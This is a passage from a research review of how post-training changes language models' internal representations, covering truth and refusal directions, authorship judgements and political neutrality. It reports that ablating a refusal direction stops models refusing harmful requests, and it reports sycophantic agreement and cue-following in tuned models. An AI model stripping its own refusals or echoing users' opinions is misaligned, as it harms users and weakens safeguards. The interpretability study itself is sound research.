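| Test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
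|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, cities | 94.7% correct | 95.9% correct |
| Truth probe, Spanish words | 95.2% correct | 98.9% correct |
| Truth probe, classes of animals | 98.8% correct | 96.5% correct |
| Effect of steering along the truth direction, cities | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

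Across all six test sets, switching to the base model's truth probe changed accuracy on Llama Instruct by between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. For Mistral, the largest change was a gain of 4.7 points. The steering effects of the base and Instruct models' truth directions differed by at most 0.04. In one example, Llama Instruct classified "The city of Paris is in China" as false with certainty, but adding either model's truth direction raised the probability of "TRUE" to 0.94.

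The base model's probe classified city statements much more accurately from the Instruct model's activations (95.9%) than from the base model's own (81.1%). Post-training may have moved true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction. But the probe has a fixed threshold, so a general shift in the activations could also have raised its accuracy.

The refusal results make the truth results more convincing, because the same kind of test on the same model detected a change. The change was less complete in some other models. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base model's refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, while removing the chat model's direction eliminated them. But in the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's direction worked nearly as well as the chat model's. Removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, and removing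 the chat direction cut them to 4%. Adding the base direction to Llama's SFT version made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model.

Post-training also changes how confident models are, and Du and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons explain this change. These neurons, in the last layer, make a model's output probabilities more or less concentrated while barely changing which token ranks first. The researchers identified ten in each model, based on the size of their output weights and how evenly they affect the vocabulary. Eight to ten of them were the same before and after post-training, with very similar weights, so the researchers concluded that entropy neurons do not explain the change in confidence. But they compared only weights, and the same neurons could still fire more or less strongly after post-training.

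### Existing features in new combinations

The representations that Du and colleagues call new may consist largely of components the base model already had. Galichin and colleagues tested this in six models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, using autoencoders with 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once. Moving from ordinary text to chat conversations, while still using the base model's activations, raised the share of variation that the autoencoders missed by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%.

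For 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the cosine similarity between the base and chat activations was below 0.9. For these tokens, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. If each model has 100 active features and they share 50, the ratio is 50/150, or about 0.33. The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so different features were often active in the two models for the same token. The base model's autoencoder still captured much of what was specific to the chat model. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that training changes when existing features activate.

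Their case study was refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this approximation reduced safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the refusal direction itself. Removing an approximation built from the 64 features most selective in the base model left about 70% of responses safe. Only five features appeared in both sets.

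But the better approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the real refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained, and some of that could be new. Autoencoders trained on the chat models also reconstructed those models' activations about 9% better than the transferred autoencoders did. The evidence therefore supports extensive reuse but doesn't rule out that post-training creates something new.

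Drift could also reconcile Galichin and colleagues' results with the asymmetry in patching, because the base model's later layers might fail to use an activation that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. Neither group tested this directly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a smaller example of reuse in Llama 3.1 8B, among attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer). The ten early heads that contributed most to agreement with a user's opinion in the instruction-tuned model already had an effect in the base model. Instruction tuning more than doubled their average effect, from 0.051 to 0.116.

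*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that SFT for reasoning repurposed features shared by the base and fine-tuned models but suppressed features specific to the base model, and that general performance fell severely. If a fact depended on a suppressed feature, the model could become worse at recalling it even though training had added nothing that contradicted it.

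### Larger models and rarer facts

The models in both internal comparisons have at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants. Behavioural tests on larger models suggest that pretraining supplies even more of the final ability as models grow. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), instruction tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on competition maths problems from 29.0% to 67.2%. On easier school problems, the base version of Llama 3 70B found a correct answer within 20 attempts 95.4% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the instruction-tuned version.

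Results for exact facts are less reassuring. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked models for the areas of 100 places and accepted answers within 5%. They sampled each model 8 to 12 times per question and took the most common answer. The base version of Gemma 3 27B was right for 88% of places and the instruction-tuned version for 59%. When both models were given the same unfinished sentence to complete, the tuned model still scored 58%. At least one sample was correct for 95% of places with the base model and 69% with the tuned model.

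Khalil and Mourad infer that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned", but their data cannot establish this, because a model may still store an area that it fails to produce in a dozen attempts. They did not examine activations, and a changed readout, which Laubrock found in smaller models, could cause the same loss. Either way, anyone who relies on the tuned model's answers would be worse off.

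The loss also varied with the training recipe. Gemma 2 27B, the same size but a generation older, dropped only from 72% to 64%. When Khalil and Mourad ran their complete question-answering system on both versions of each model, the tuned Gemma 3 27B scored 0.085 points lower than the untuned version on a scale from 0 to 1, while the tuned Gemma 2 27B scored no lower.

The effect also depended on the type of fact. From the base Gemma 3 27B to the tuned version used through its chat interface, scores for the areas of places fell from 0.820 to 0.617, but scores for which countries share a border fell only from 0.958 to 0.946. The city locations that Du and colleagues tested are probably more like shared borders than areas, so their results may describe the facts that post-training is least likely to disturb.

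### What a stable direction leaves open

Simple statements also make it hard to tell what the truth direction represents. Du and colleagues computed it at the twelfth layer of Llama 3.1 8B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found two directions of roughly equal strength at about the same depth in the Instruct version. One separates true from false statements of any form, while the other does so for affirmative statements but gives the opposite result for negated ones. None of the six sets in Du and colleagues' probe tests consists of negated statements, so those tests cannot distinguish the two directions.

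In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), classifiers that used only the words of the statements scored close to chance on most of the standard sets, so wording alone does not explain the probes' accuracy. But probes can learn something narrower than truth. For Llama 2 13B, a published probe trained on "x is larger than y" classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly. The figure for Llama 2 70B was 55%. Poulis and colleagues found truth directions reliable mainly for recalled facts. When a model had to count or calculate before it could judge a statement, the directions emerged in later layers and probes generalised less well.

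Du and colleagues write in their main text that they found the truth direction using prompts with worked examples, but according to their appendix they used bare statements for this step. Poulis and colleagues found that explicitly asking a model to assess correctness changes the direction, so a comparison made with one kind of prompt may not hold for the other.

The truth direction is an average over hundreds of statements, so it could stay stable even if post-training changed how the model represents a single fact. Suppose post-training moved "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from the middle of the true group to the middle of the false group. In a set with 748 true statements, the true group's average would move by only 1/748 of the distance between the groups, and the direction would hardly change. Probe accuracy might not reveal the change either. A probe that is 95% accurate misclassifies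 about 75 of the 1,496 city statements, and Du and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the errors before and after post-training could involve different cities. To find out whether post-training altered a particular fact, a researcher would have to compare how the model represents that fact before and after.

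## How post-training changes the use of what is represented

A model can keep its truth direction through post-training and still answer differently, because the answer depends on how later computations use the represented information. To detect a change in that use, a researcher needs a judgement with a known correct answer and activations that clearly contain the evidence for it. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a human or an AI wrote a given text.

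### Why authorship is a clean test

A model that names the wrong capital may never have learned the right one, or may have failed to retrieve it. Authorship is a property of the text in the prompt, so judging it doesn't require recalling a fact. The experimenter knows who wrote each text and can use simple word statistics to check that it contains usable clues. The experimenter can also choose texts that the models are unlikely to have seen in training.

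Laubrock assembled three German corpora. The first contains 300 chat messages, cut to 25 words each. Students wrote 61 for the study, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the other 239 on the same topics, in the style of a private group chat. The second contains 103 newspaper segments, 38 by a local journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4. The third pairs 119 summaries of textbook chapters with ChatGPT's summaries of the same chapters.

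The models, which have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, are two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, Apertus 1.5 8B, and OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. For OLMo 3, the main comparison used the "Think" version, which its developers trained for explicit reasoning. Each model received a plain German prompt that presented the text and asked for one word, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). Its score for a text was the log probability of "KI" minus that of "Mensch", averaged over both orders of the options. Base and post-trained versions received the same prompt, so chat format could not explain a difference in their answers.

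### Separable texts and inverted answers

Linear probes at the last position of the prompt separated human from AI texts well in every model, but the models' own answers did not. The table gives the sensitivity (d′) of the answers before and after post-training, and the median sensitivity of the probes.

| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
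| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
| Median probe | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

Many of the values are negative, which means human texts tended to score higher for "AI" than AI texts did. A general preference for one answer cannot produce this.

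Large gaps between probes and answers also occur on tasks other than authorship. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested a very small Qwen3 model on a grammatical construction called subject control (in "Anna promised Ben to leave", Anna is the one leaving). The model answered 25% of the questions correctly, while a probe reached 90%. But a gap like this can arise because the model is biased towards one answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen3 model of the same size 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered "YES" every time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96. The difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked them nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.89, and moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to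 81%. The base model already had the same bias, so preference training had not introduced it.

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain Laubrock's negative values, since d′ does not depend on where the cut-off lies. Villuri and colleagues themselves found a similar inversion. When a larger Qwen3 model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO", its scores in one arrangement ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards (AUC 0.03), which no change of cut-off could correct.

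To find out what explained the inverted answers, Laubrock compared the scores for the chat messages with 34 properties of the texts. Most post-trained models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and low readability as signs of AI authorship. In this corpus, however, the students used more adjectives and long words, while the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. The models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI prose, though Laubrock could not test this directly.

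The clues also differ between kinds of text. In the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, a probe trained on the newspaper segments put the chat messages in the wrong order. A model that applied one rule to all texts could therefore score well on one corpus and below chance on another. The negative values do not show that the models represent authorship in general and then report the opposite.

### How large the decline was and when it arose

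Post-training lowered sensitivity in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Average sensitivity fell in all six model families, but only slightly in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Few of the base models were very sensitive to begin with. Only Gemma 3 12B judged one of the corpora well before post-training, and small disturbances can easily reorder texts when a judgement is close to chance.

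The results also depended on the prompt. Laubrock repeated the comparisons with a paraphrased question and with the question placed before the text. Across the three prompts, the average decline was 0.29, and 39 of 54 comparisons showed a decrease. But only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and corpus showed a decline with all three prompts. This is good evidence of an average effect in these models, but weak evidence of an effect in most individual combinations.

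Checkpoints that the developers of Apertus and OLMo released from each stage of post-training show that the decline came with SFT in most cases. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT, then changed little, scoring −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after the final reinforcement learning. Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and remained near zero. One exception was OLMo 3's conversational version, whose judgements of the chat messages declined only with DPO.

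With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, sensitivity to the chat messages rose reliably in 8 of 11 cases, so part of the failure came from a mistaken idea of which features indicate AI authorship, which examples could correct. That mistake did not account for the decline, however, because when Laubrock compared five pairs of models with 16 examples in the prompt, the base model kept its lead in every pair.

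The results above all come from small models. In pilot work on the chat messages, Laubrock asked four commercial models for a verdict and a confidence rating. Each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages "AI". GPT-5.4-mini's ratings tended to rank the messages in the wrong order (AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt), but Claude Opus 4.6's ratings tended to rank them correctly (AUC between 0.69 and 0.90). The inversion may therefore weaken or disappear in larger models, even where their verdicts remain poor.

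### From too little weight on a stated base rate to too much

Post-training also changed how the models used information about the share of AI texts. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. The odds that a text is by an AI are 1 to 4 at 20% and 4 to 1 at 80%, which is 16 times higher. A judge who combined this information with the evidence from each text would score every text ln 16, or 2.77, higher at 80% than at 20%.

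The base models' scores rose by 0.18 to 1.40, well short of this benchmark. After post-training, five of the six models overshot it, with increases of 3.67 to 10.93. The largest increase, in Gemma 3 12B, multiplied the odds by about 56,000. The sixth model, OLMo 3 Think, had an increase of 1.21, about the same as its base model.

The post-trained models' scores also varied more from text to text, so part of the change reflects a general increase in confidence. Relative to this variation, the weight of the base rate still increased in five families, but by less than in the raw figures. Wording also affected the size of the shift. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the increase dropped from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the human share first. Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat the sentence more as a hint about the expected answer than as background information.

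In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a cue favouring a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to their values without the cue undid 69% to 92% of the resulting switches to the wrong answer. Most base models already followed such cues in plain text. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed cues in chat format as often as a model that had gone through full supervised fine-tuning.

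The examples extended an existing tendency to a new format without teaching the model anything about the questions. The effect of the cues also grew from DPO to the final reinforcement learning stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. SFT therefore isn't the only stage that can change a readout, although it accounts for most of the decline in authorship judgements.

### Which weights and which positions

Laubrock used Apertus and OLMo 2 to find where in the network SFT had its effect on authorship. Stitching together layers from the base and SFT models suggested that the effect arose in the early layers. On the textbook summaries, a hybrid with the first 8 layers of the Apertus base model and the remaining 24 from the SFT model had a sensitivity of 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the SFT model. The opposite hybrid, with the SFT model's first 8 layers, had a sensitivity of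 −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's first 6 layers with those of the SFT model was enough to lower its sensitivity to the SFT model's level.

The −0.50 in Apertus is far below the value for either original model, so the hybrid did more than transmit the effect of SFT. On the chat messages, using the base model's early layers removed the effect of SFT in Apertus and most of it in OLMo 2, but producing the effect took the first 16 SFT layers, not just the first 8. The early layers matter, but the exact depth is uncertain.

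The results of activation patching at layer 16, halfway up the network, at first seem to conflict with this. Patching the base model's activations for the text into the SFT version of Apertus left its sensitivity near chance, at −0.11. Patching in the base model's activations for the positions after the text, which hold the question and the cue for the answer, raised sensitivity to 0.41. In the reverse direction, the base model's sensitivity stayed at 0.43 with the SFT model's activations for the text and fell to −0.42 with the SFT model's activations for the positions after it. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

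The two findings are compatible because stitching tests which layers' weights carry the change, whereas patching tests which positions in the prompt hold it at a given depth. A layer applies the same weights at every position, so if SFT alters the early layers' weights, the positions after the text can receive different information from it, even if the text's own activations barely change. By layer 16 this information has already reached the later positions, so replacing the activations there removes it, but replacing the text's activations does not.

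SFT could still have changed how the models encoded the text in lower layers, so Laubrock also patched other layers. In OLMo 2, the text activations did not transfer the decline at any layer. In Apertus, inserting the SFT model's text activations into the base model at layers 2 to 12 transferred between 22% and 46% of the decline. In both models, only the positions after the text carried the difference from layer 14 onwards. SFT thus changed both how Apertus encoded the text in its lower layers and how it used the text later.

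Probe transfer supports the same division. At the text positions, probes trained on one version of a model lost an average of at most 0.15 in d′ when applied to the other. Only the chat messages test this well, because most of the other probes already scored at the maximum. At the answer position, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. Newly trained probes could still decode authorship there, but in four of the six families they did worse on at least one corpus after post-training. Some information therefore no longer reached the answer position in a form that a linear probe could use.

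Other studies have found a similar division in other tasks. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, trained probes on five yes-or-no judgements, including grammar, stereotypes and world knowledge. Instruction-tuned models carried about as much relevant information as their base models at the tokens of the sentence being judged, but substantially more at the tokens of the answer. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused*, found that a base model represented an event's moral framing, but that this representation had no causal effect on the model's verdict. In the instruction-tuned version, the verdict depended on the framing. Both results are consistent with post-training connecting existing information to the answer. The connection in the second study may be undesirable, since rewording the description of an event shouldn't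 change a moral judgement of it.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the stored activations of earlier tokens between base models and versions fine-tuned with LoRA. The swap could transfer the fine-tuned behaviour to the base model or remove it from the fine-tuned one. A change in readout can therefore take effect while the model is processing the prompt.

### Negated statements, where post-training helped

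Other researchers cannot rerun the experiments on the authorship corpora, because the students have not consented to publication, the newspaper texts are confidential and the textbooks are under copyright. Laubrock therefore repeated the central analyses on 748 public pairs of negated statements about the locations of cities. On these pairs, post-training mostly had the opposite effect.

In all six base models, a probe at the last position separated true from false negated statements perfectly, which gives the maximum d′ of 4.54. Several of the models separated them much less well in their answers. The Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88, meaning it tended to rank false statements above true ones, and SFT raised this to the maximum. OLMo 2 rose from 0.80 to 3.36 with SFT and ended at 3.10. The two Gemma 3 models also improved, from 0.06 to 3.46 and from 1.97 to 4.54, but their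 starting points are uncertain because the base versions put no more than about a third of their probability on the words "True" and "False". Qwen3 and OLMo 3 were at the maximum before post-training; Qwen3 stayed there, and OLMo 3 dropped to 3.80.

The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 answered "False" to nearly everything. In these two base models, probes trained on affirmative statements were insensitive to the "not" in negated statements, so they ranked those statements backwards. The models' own scores may have had the same problem. After SFT, such probes no longer reversed the ranking. Laubrock did not check whether the models' answers to individual statements followed the probes.

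Post-training helped much less with affirmative statements about diverse facts. The OLMo 2 base model already judged these with a sensitivity of 1.79, close to the probe's 2.15, and post-training raised this only to 1.84. The base model's answers were limited mainly by the information it represented, so using that information better could improve them only a little. For negated statements, the base model represented the information but did not use it in its answers.

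In OLMo 2, the repair changed the encoding of the statements. Laubrock inserted the SFT model's activations for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12, which transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could evidently use a better representation once they received one. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the improvement did not come just from the SFT model processing the statement after seeing the task. In Apertus, the same exchange transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement appeared at the positions after the statement. The largest shares transferred in the two Gemma 3 models were 19% and 45%.

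In OLMo 2, a probe at the last position scored perfectly both before and after SFT, although the model had changed how it represented the statement earlier in the network. An unchanged probe score at one position therefore does not show that the representation stayed the same elsewhere.

### Two thousand labels that helped and harmed

The training data may help explain why post-training improved one judgement and worsened the other. Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations in the SFT data for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a text came from a human or an AI. A sample of the Apertus data gave a similar result. Post-training may improve a readout when the data contain valid examples of the judgement, and otherwise alter it as a side effect of other training. But two datasets are too few to establish this, and the search could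 have missed unusually worded requests.

So Laubrock changed the fine-tuning data directly. Each run fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs added nearly 2,000 authorship judgements of German news texts, with either correct or random labels. Others added unrelated judgements about the topic of the same texts. The table gives the sensitivity of the models' authorship judgements after fine-tuning.

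| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News texts like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the models' judgements of whether news was written by a human or an AI, and the improvement carried over to newspaper segments by a different AI and to textbook summaries. The same labels made their judgements of chat messages worse than chance. The features that distinguish AI from human news tend to indicate the opposite in chats, so a rule that works for news misleads on chats. A new probe could still decode the chats' authorship almost as well as in the base model (1.32 compared with 1.42), so the models had kept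 that information.

Laubrock tested this explanation by scoring each of the 300 chat messages with a probe trained on news in the base model. The models' answers correlated with these scores at 0.68 after training with correct labels, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Scores from a classifier that used only the words of the news texts correlated with the answers at 0.32. The fine-tuned models therefore seem to have used features that the base model already represented, rather than just a new list of suspicious words.

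The experiment used one base model and small LoRA updates, and it does not explain the original decline. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone left the answers close to the base model's. OLMo 2's official SFT, which updated all the weights on the full dataset, lowered them to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Nobody has yet identified which conversations caused the drop.

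The experiment does show that a readout can become much better or much worse without a corresponding gain or loss of knowledge. A developer could easily miss the damage, because this model, after fine-tuning on correctly labelled news, would score almost perfectly on more news while judging chat messages backwards.

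## Training for political neutrality

The experimenter knew the right answer to every question in the authorship tests, but many political questions have no agreed answer. A developer who wants a neutral model therefore has to train it in how to handle disagreement. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) makes neutrality a condition of selling language models to the federal government by requiring contracts to cover two principles. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

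Some officials also argue that political constraints make models less truthful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In announcing it, the FTC (2026) argued that companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate. The effect on truthfulness depends partly on whether neutrality training changes what a model represents about politics or only what it outputs.

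### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for partisan structure inside the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam derived a partisan direction from a linear probe of the Instruct model's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of 32, the probe separated the two parties' tweets with an AUC of 0.935. Republican tweets had an average score of 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086, with positive scores indicating Republican-leaning text.

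Tam then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences. Some were about contested policies ("Abortion access in America should be..."), and others were about history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The table shows the activations' scores along the partisan direction.

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
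| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The range shrank from 1.753 to 0.399, and the text became balanced. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote about the American Civil Liberties Union in the first person plural. The Instruct model described the Medicare proposal, listed the organisation's main issues, and gave arguments for and against abortion.

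Nearly all the Instruct model's scores were on the Republican side, although its answers did not lean right. To find out why, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the tweets. A constant that reflected the average tweet accounted for 68% of the mean score. The single feature that contributed most responded to numbered lists, citations and formal prose. These were more common in Republican tweets, so the partisan direction measures writing style as well as party.

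Tam also identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. All five were inactive on all 84 prompts in the Instruct model, but they were rarely active in the base model either. There, the anti-Biden feature was active on a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and a social-justice feature was active on six prompts, including ones about breakfast and buying a car.

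The change across all features was much larger. The 84 prompts activated 706 different features in the base model and 244 in the Instruct model. On an average prompt, the two models shared only 18 of their 64 active features. This is an overlap of about 0.16 on the measure Galichin and colleagues used, within the range they found for the tokens that chat training had changed most.

Finally, Tam steered both models on 12 prompts, using two of the political features, three stylistic features and the full partisan direction. The base model called federal diversity programmes a good idea without steering, but "a joke" when steered with the anti-Biden feature. The Instruct model still described the programmes neutrally when steered the same way. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure intact but stops it from affecting the output.

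### Whether the connection is severed

The probe shows that the Instruct model still represents the difference between the parties' tweets, so post-training has not erased this knowledge, but it does not show that the base model represented the difference in the same way. Tam warns in a footnote that the base model's scores have no clear partisan meaning because the probe was trained on the Instruct model. A probe trained on the base model could settle this. Du and colleagues' results for the same two models suggest that either result is possible, since the truth direction carried over between them but the refusal direction largely did not.

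The narrower range of scores is also hard to interpret. The Instruct model's standard deviation of 0.07 is about the same as that of the Democratic tweets, 0.073. The base model's scores may be widely scattered because the direction doesn't fit its activations, rather than because its representations are more partisan. The Heritage Foundation prompt also widens the range, but the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20 without it.

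Prompt format may also have contributed. The Instruct model's outputs read like replies to a user, which suggests that Tam gave it the prompts in chat format. If Tam measured activations at the end of the prompt, they would all have come from the same formatting marker, which could make the scores more alike. Tam's main text doesn't specify the format or the measurement position.

"Severed" overstates the steering results. Tam cites earlier work in which pushing this Instruct model along the full partisan direction changed its text, sometimes reversing its stance and sometimes moving it the wrong way. In the new experiment, the strongest push along the full direction moved the score by 12, while the strongest pushes along the two political features moved it by less than 1.5. The Instruct model may need a larger push. The score moved equally in both models because adding a direction guarantees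 this.

Steering also changed some of the base model's responses less than in the example about diversity programmes. When steered towards progressive advocacy, the model called abortion access "a right, not a privilege", but it had used the same words without steering. The results support the weaker conclusion that post-training made the output less sensitive to these two features.

If the partisan structure is intact, it may be knowledge of partisanship rather than a hidden political opinion. A neutral model, like a political reporter, has to recognise Republican and Democratic arguments to describe them fairly. Tam thinks the model keeps this knowledge but could produce partisan text again if it infers a user's politics.

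The study covers one small model. It compares that model before and after all of Meta's post-training, so it cannot separate the effect of neutrality training from the effects of learning to follow instructions or write more formally.

### The leftward shift in survey answers

Surveys suggest that the same stage of training makes models more partisan. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on policy questions from a large US election survey. The models had to answer "Support" or "Oppose". The paper scored their answers on a scale derived from the responses of 60,000 voters, where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about 4.2.

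On the 2022 questions, the base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored near the centre, while Llama's scored −1.73. The tuned versions all scored around −2.75, a leftward shift of 1.0 points for Llama, 2.9 for Falcon and 3.4 for Qwen. All three also shifted left on the 2024 questions. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the partisan lean or substantially amplifies it.

But a model can score near the centre without being moderate. The three base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. The researchers excluded a fourth, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. The other three gave mostly the same answers in either order, but so would a model that simply preferred the word "Support", and it could also score near the centre if the survey mixed liberal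 and conservative proposals.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, demonstrated the problem with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. They varied the order and labels of the options so that a model that ignored the questions would score at the centre. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre, and 50% of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, the rate expected by chance. About 70% of Gemma 3 27B's answers pointed in that direction.

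Part of the leftward shift after post-training may therefore come from models answering more consistently, which makes an existing lean visible. This could also explain why *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models had the strongest preference for left-leaning German parties. Models can also show a lean without post-training. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites studies that found a liberal lean in text from GPT-2, an early model without assistant training.

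A shift in survey answers also doesn't prove that the training data promoted a political position. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral. The models' test scores often shifted significantly, but political text did not shift them more often than neutral text did.

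### Forced choices and open questions

Forced-choice and open-ended tests can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer a probability of 55% on each of 46 questions. If researchers record only its most likely answers, they will count 46 left-wing answers and the model will appear strongly partisan. The same model could present both sides every time when asked to discuss those issues freely. Aldahoul and colleagues used the most common answer from ten runs when they compared base and tuned models, so their scores reflect how consistently a model leans left more than how strongly.

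The role a prompt assigns also matters. Aldahoul and colleagues asked the models to pretend to be US voters. When they instead asked all 43 models to answer "as an LLM", several refused to take positions, but those that still answered mostly gave similar answers to before. Post-training may therefore teach a model not to take sides as an assistant without preventing it from doing so in another role.

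Tam goes further and suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of forced-choice questions, which prevent a model from hedging. Debevc and colleagues found evidence against this when they let models write a free answer before choosing an option. This should have moved scores towards the centre if forced choice had caused the lean, but economic scores moved left by 0.65 points on a scale from −10 to 10, and by 1.91 points when Qwen models reasoned first. The evidence is limited because the 0.65-point shift could be due to chance and the comparison used only 12 matched prompts per model.

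Open-ended tests have also found a political lean in some models. In the *Washington Post* article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked models questions that people might put to a chatbot. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time.

### Truthfulness training and political lean

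If training a model to be truthful also made it more left-leaning, a developer might find it hard to satisfy both of the government's principles. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested for this effect in reward models, the networks that score answers during RLHF. They trained base models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements, covering science, common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia and basic facts about the world. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

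In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size. Fulay and colleagues had removed the little political content they found in the training data, so that content does not explain the gap. They also trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the generated basic facts but not on the other three datasets, so style is probably not the main explanation.

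The results by topic do not fit well with one possible explanation, that the facts themselves favour the left. Left-leaning statements about labour unions scored 0.23 higher than right-leaning ones, but the gap for climate change was only 0.07, even though scientific evidence bears directly on that political dispute. On taxation and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher. Many of the disputes are also about values. A dataset of scientific facts cannot settle whether the state should execute murderers, for example.

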